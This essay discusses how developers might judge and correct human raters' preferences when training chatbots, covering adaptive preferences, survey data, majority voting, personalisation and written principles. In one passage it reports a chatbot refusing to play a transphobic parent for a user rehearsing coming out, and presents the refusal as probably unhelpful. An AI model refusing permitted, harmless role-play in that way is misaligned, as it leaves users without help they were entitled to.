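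Deciding what an informed rater needs to know is partly a value judgement. Before comparing two answers about eating meat, for example, a rater could learn about nutrition, prices or slaughterhouses, and any of these might change which answer they prefer.

A third standard is whether the choice stays the same when irrelevant conditions change. As Fumagalli explains, the economists Bernheim and Rangel treat one option as clearly better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice changes with an irrelevant condition, such as the order of the options, they leave open which option is better, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake.

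"Never" is too strict if applied literally to raters, because even a rater with a settled preference sometimes makes a mistake. A developer would need a looser rule and would also have to decide which changes are irrelevant. A change in screen position clearly is, but changes in tone and length are harder to judge.

The last standard is a moral one that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Gabriel argues that a chatbot needs moral limits because some people want to harm others or control how they live. More information may not change what these people want, since on David Hume's view a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still have cruel aims. A moral standard is difficult to use, though, because people disagree about morality, often for good reasons.

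### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) defines adaptive preference formation as unconsciously altering one's preferences in light of the available options. The standard illustration is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes the economist Amartya Sen's best-known example, a survey taken in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that relied on these answers would have given the men priority for healthcare.

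Philosophers disagree about how to recognise such preferences. Jon Elster looks for a flaw in how the preference formed, such as the fox's self-deception. Martha Nussbaum looks at its content, and would discount a preference for living without basic goods such as health or bodily integrity. Elizabeth Barnes objects that this would dismiss disabled people who are happy with their lives. Nussbaum's approach may also be circular, because she draws up her list by consulting people with reliable preferences, and people count as reliable only if they value what is on the list.

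*What are Adaptive Preferences?* makes the useful point that a preference can be a good guide to what is best for someone in their circumstances but a bad guide to what they are owed. A widow who gives her food to her children may be choosing rationally, but her contentment is not a reason to give medical care to someone else instead.

The same distinction helps with dialect. In the study cited earlier, speakers of African American Language trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect. A developer can respect that preference by replying in standard English, without calling these users irrational or concluding that they should accept less accurate answers when they write in the dialect. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader warns that treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy makes it especially easy to discount what deprived people say about their own lives.

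### What 1,500 people said they want

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly how a chatbot should behave. PRISM's participants wrote a few sentences on this before their conversations, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. The table shows how many people mentioned each of several values.

| Value or behaviour | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
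|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Safety restrictions | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

These counts are approximate. One person classified all the answers and a second classified a tenth of them, and the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). The answers averaged 40 words, so people who didn't mention something may still want it or take it for granted.

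Truthfulness was the only value that came close to majority support, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A chatbot that always followed expert consensus would satisfy the first group, but the last group might think it was censoring facts.

Other demands conflict. Some participants wanted emotional support, and one wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Others found a human-like chatbot creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. Some people wanted protection from harmful content, while others complained of censorship or of a chatbot that had flagged their fiction.

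Many survey respondents attached conditions, such as no rude language unless the user asks for it. A reward model could learn this rule from enough comparisons with and without a request for rudeness, because it reads the user's request along with the answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore go too far when they argue that choices between two answers cannot capture such rules. The survey question also invited people to describe how the chatbot should adapt to different contexts, which probably made such conditions more common.

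People don't always choose what they say they want. The researchers checked a random 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained errors, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier finding that raters miss errors, especially in confident answers.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that errors persist in well-funded models because current methods fail to identify what people want. A simpler explanation is that developers know people want accuracy but have not worked out how to achieve it.

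### Five choices, four standards

The table applies each standard to five kinds of choice. Some entries are debatable, and the reasons follow.

| What the rater preferred | Verifiable fact | Reflection | Irrelevant changes | Moral standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confident false answer | Mistake | Most raters would change their choice | Mistake if only the tone decided it | Mistake if the error could hurt someone |
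| A longer answer | Usually doesn't settle it | Depends on whether the extra text helped | Mistake if the extra text added nothing | Usually doesn't settle it |
| Religious consolation | Doesn't settle it | Most believers would keep their choice | No fault if the choice is stable | Acceptable for people who want it |
| A standard English answer over an equally good one in dialect | No factual reason for the choice | Raters would differ | Depends on whether dialect is relevant | Wrong if it leads to worse service |
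| A toxic answer over a refusal | Usually doesn't settle it | Raters would differ | No fault if the choice is stable | Depends on who could be harmed |

The standards come closest to agreement when raters prefer a confident false answer, but not every rater would accept the correction. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. Correcting that person's choice would favour the accurate answer, but a developer could not honestly describe it as giving the person what they wanted.

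A preference for a longer answer can be a mistake or a sound judgement, depending on what the extra words add. A developer could cut the repetition from an answer, keep every fact, and ask raters to compare the two versions. A rater who still picks the longer one may be mistaking length for effort, or may find that the repetition makes the answer easier to follow. Asking the rater why would help, and it would do fairly little harm to correct a sound preference or leave a mistaken one alone.

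Religious consolation is a harder case because people disagree about what an informed person would believe. An atheist may expect a well-informed believer to lose their faith, and a believer may expect a well-informed atheist to find it. If "informed" means having the right view about God, nobody can apply the standard without first settling that disagreement. A more useful test would be whether the rater, given their own beliefs, still endorses the answer after thinking about it.

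Turning to faith after a death can be a way of making peace with a loss that nobody can reverse, so it seems a particularly poor candidate for correction. A critic might object that the mourner resembles the fox, since what they really want is out of reach, but Breakey points out in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. The better objection is that a reward model trained on this choice might offer prayers to other users who don't want them.

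In the dialect case, a user who prefers replies in standard English is making a harmless choice about their own conversation. But if raters' choices teach a reward model to score dialect lower everywhere, people who never made that choice may get worse answers. The effect on them is the same whether or not the raters had thought their preference over.

Developers need to consider how toxic content would be used before they correct votes for it. One PRISM participant wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the chatbot refused to play the parent. A good rehearsal would have included hateful language, but it might have helped the participant and would not have hurt anyone else. Another person might want the same language to send to a stranger. Automatically reversing every vote for a toxic answer over a refusal would treat both requests the same way.

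### Letting the majority decide

A developer who trains on everyone's choices without changing any doesn't have to call anybody's preference mistaken. Gabriel's case for majority voting gives this approach some support. Voting may produce better decisions, treats people as equals, and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. It can also make a decision legitimate, which matters for systems that operate on a national or global scale.

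Gabriel makes that case for votes on a system's principles, alongside discussion, but is much more sceptical of adding up preferences continuously. Preference data don't have the legitimacy of an election. Raters don't necessarily represent the people who will use the chatbot, and even when they do, someone comparing two replies to a bereaved user has no reason to think they are voting on how the chatbot should treat everyone.

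Majority rule is also a poor way to settle matters that don't need a single answer. Among PRISM participants who took a clear side on human-like behaviour, 63% wanted it. As in the earlier examples, RLHF on preferences split this way could produce a chatbot that behaves like a human nearly all the time, even with people who find this creepy.

### Giving people different answers

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. The argument is strongest when people differ in several ways at once. If 60% of users share the majority's taste in formality, 60% in detail and 60% in tone, and these tastes are independent, a chatbot that follows the majority on all three will fully suit only 22% of users.

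Gârbacea says that personalisation helps people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. It also respects people's right to decide what they value. Personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks.

The main worry is that a chatbot which fits people's existing views will entrench them. It may keep supplying arguments they already accept, so they never see the ones that might change their minds. It could also gradually shift their preferences towards whatever benefits the company, while appearing to follow their wishes. A better score on LaMP doesn't rule out entrenchment, because a chatbot that matches people's preferences well may be just as good at entrenching them.

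Gârbacea takes the risk seriously but argues that pooled training also influences people's views. One study cited in the paper found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Many users may want a chatbot that sometimes challenges them, and the chatbot could learn that preference too.

The proposed solution is bounded personalisation, which sorts a chatbot's behaviour into three categories:

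| Treatment | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Topics that involve values, sensitive content, vulnerable people |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

This is a sensible starting point, and it handles several of the five cases well. People who like long answers can get them, and the vaccine sceptic still gets accurate information. But religious consolation falls into the middle category, where the chatbot needs a rule for when to offer it and when to introduce a different view. People disagree about that rule too, so personalisation leaves fewer decisions to make collectively but doesn't remove the hardest ones.

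The claim that nobody ends up worse off is also doubtful. Personalisation requires detailed records of each user. A company could infer users' politics or health from these records, which Gârbacea lists among the dangers. In the PRISM survey, 12% of people asked for a chatbot that adapts to the user or the situation, but only some of them wanted it to learn about them personally.

### Correcting choices towards what raters would want on reflection

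Someone who asks for the truth and then picks the answer with more errors would probably welcome a correction. This is the best argument for adjusting preference data, because it is based on the rater's own aims. In the method by Horter and colleagues, an AI judge reduces the weight of choices that look biased. The method assumes that people have true preferences which their biases sometimes hide.

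Horter and colleagues accept that this risks paternalism, since an AI model overrules what people explicitly chose. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people use mental shortcuts to save time, and that a chatbot needs these shortcuts less.

That defence works for the puzzle about Linda, the bank teller, because one answer is provably wrong and most people can follow the proof. It doesn't extend to preferences for warmth, length or faith, where no experiment has shown that one choice is the rational one. An AI judge asked to find bias in such choices may apply the leanings of its own training data.

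Corrections are easiest to defend when the rater could check them. A developer can show raters that an answer was false, or that they switched their choice when the order of the answers changed, and ask them to choose again. This costs more than using an AI judge, but the developer learns what raters think on reflection instead of guessing. Some raters will keep their original choice, and the developer will then have to defend any correction on other grounds, such as accuracy or harm to others.

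### Letting principles or experts overrule raters

Written principles can protect people whom raters would neglect. A rule that a chatbot must be equally accurate in every dialect applies no matter how many raters prefer standard English, and outsiders can read the rule and object to it. Gabriel favours principles partly because they can combine several aims, as John Stuart Mill's harm principle does by letting people do as they wish unless they harm someone else.

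Experts have a similar advantage on questions of fact. One PRISM participant who knew a great deal about Italian comics kept testing a model until it made up something that most people would not have noticed was false. But expertise in one subject doesn't give anyone authority over another, so a doctor who can overrule a rater about a drug dose can't do the same about whether a dying patient should hear about God.

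The main objection to written principles is that somebody still has to interpret them. For example, religious consolation may comfort a user but assert something nobody can verify, so a principle in favour of comforting users can conflict with one against making unverifiable claims. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites recent findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that raters who apply principles are like judges, and that current methods give these raters too much freedom with too little scrutiny. It also warns of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles creates a false sense that a system is ethical.

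Who writes the principles matters just as much. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes of AI ethics in which companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an instruction in Anthropic's 2023 principles to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive "to a non-western audience". That audience is most of the world's population, and its members disagree about what is offensive. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to involve the public in writing such principles, and it was limited to Americans.

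### Who decides which groups count

All these approaches depend on how people are divided into groups. A developer who records age and ethnicity but not religion can't find out whether a correction has mostly affected religious people. Splitting people into more groups doesn't always help, because each group gets smaller and its members may not see themselves as belonging to it.

Developers may also leave out some people's choices altogether. Gabriel asks whether a system that learns from human behaviour should ignore people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable, and gives sociopaths and fundamentalists as examples. Most people would agree to ignore sociopaths. But people often use "fundamentalist" for believers stricter than themselves, so a developer who excludes fundamentalists may also exclude many ordinary believers.

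Since people won't agree on a moral theory, Gabriel suggests looking for a fair way to choose principles, and discusses three:

- **Shared principles.** Developers could start from human rights, which people in many cultures accept for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but settle few everyday cases, while rights to goods such as healthcare give more guidance and have less support.
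- **The veil of ignorance.** In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be devout or secular would probably want a chatbot that offers religious comfort only to people who welcome it. The weakness is that a real person, with real beliefs, has to imagine what would be chosen.
- **Voting and discussion.** People could vote on principles after debating them. This gives the result legitimacy, but somebody first has to decide who votes, and a permanent minority can lose every time.

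Gabriel adds that the process should allow for widespread moral error, because many societies have accepted injustices that now seem obvious. This is a reason to protect some minority views even when nearly everyone thinks they are mistaken. Small groups can be wrong too, so the possibility of error sometimes counts against minority views as well.

The danger is greatest when a developer treats a disputed correction as a technical one. Suppose an AI judge using Horter and colleagues' formula, with the settings from the earlier example, gives a 90% probability that bias explains a preference for religious consolation and a 10% probability that it explains a preference for a secular alternative. When the two answers have equal scores, about 55 religious raters' choices would affect training only as much as one secular rater's, yet the developer could truthfully report that it had removed no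 raters.

Checking the demographics of the remaining raters may not reveal that a filter has removed many raters who share a view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the differences in raters' inconsistency scores, yet a filter based on those scores would tend to remove the raters who judged prompts less harmful. The remaining raters could have much the same mix of ages, ethnicities and politics as before but include far fewer people with a more permissive view of harm.

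A developer can guard against suppressing a reasonable view by comparing the average choices, and who made them, before and after a correction. The correction should also treat opposing views alike, so that if religious comfort counts as an appeal to emotion, warm secular comfort does too. People who hold the affected view should have a chance to explain it before the correction takes effect. Keeping the original choices takes little effort and lets the developer undo a correction that turns out to be wrong.
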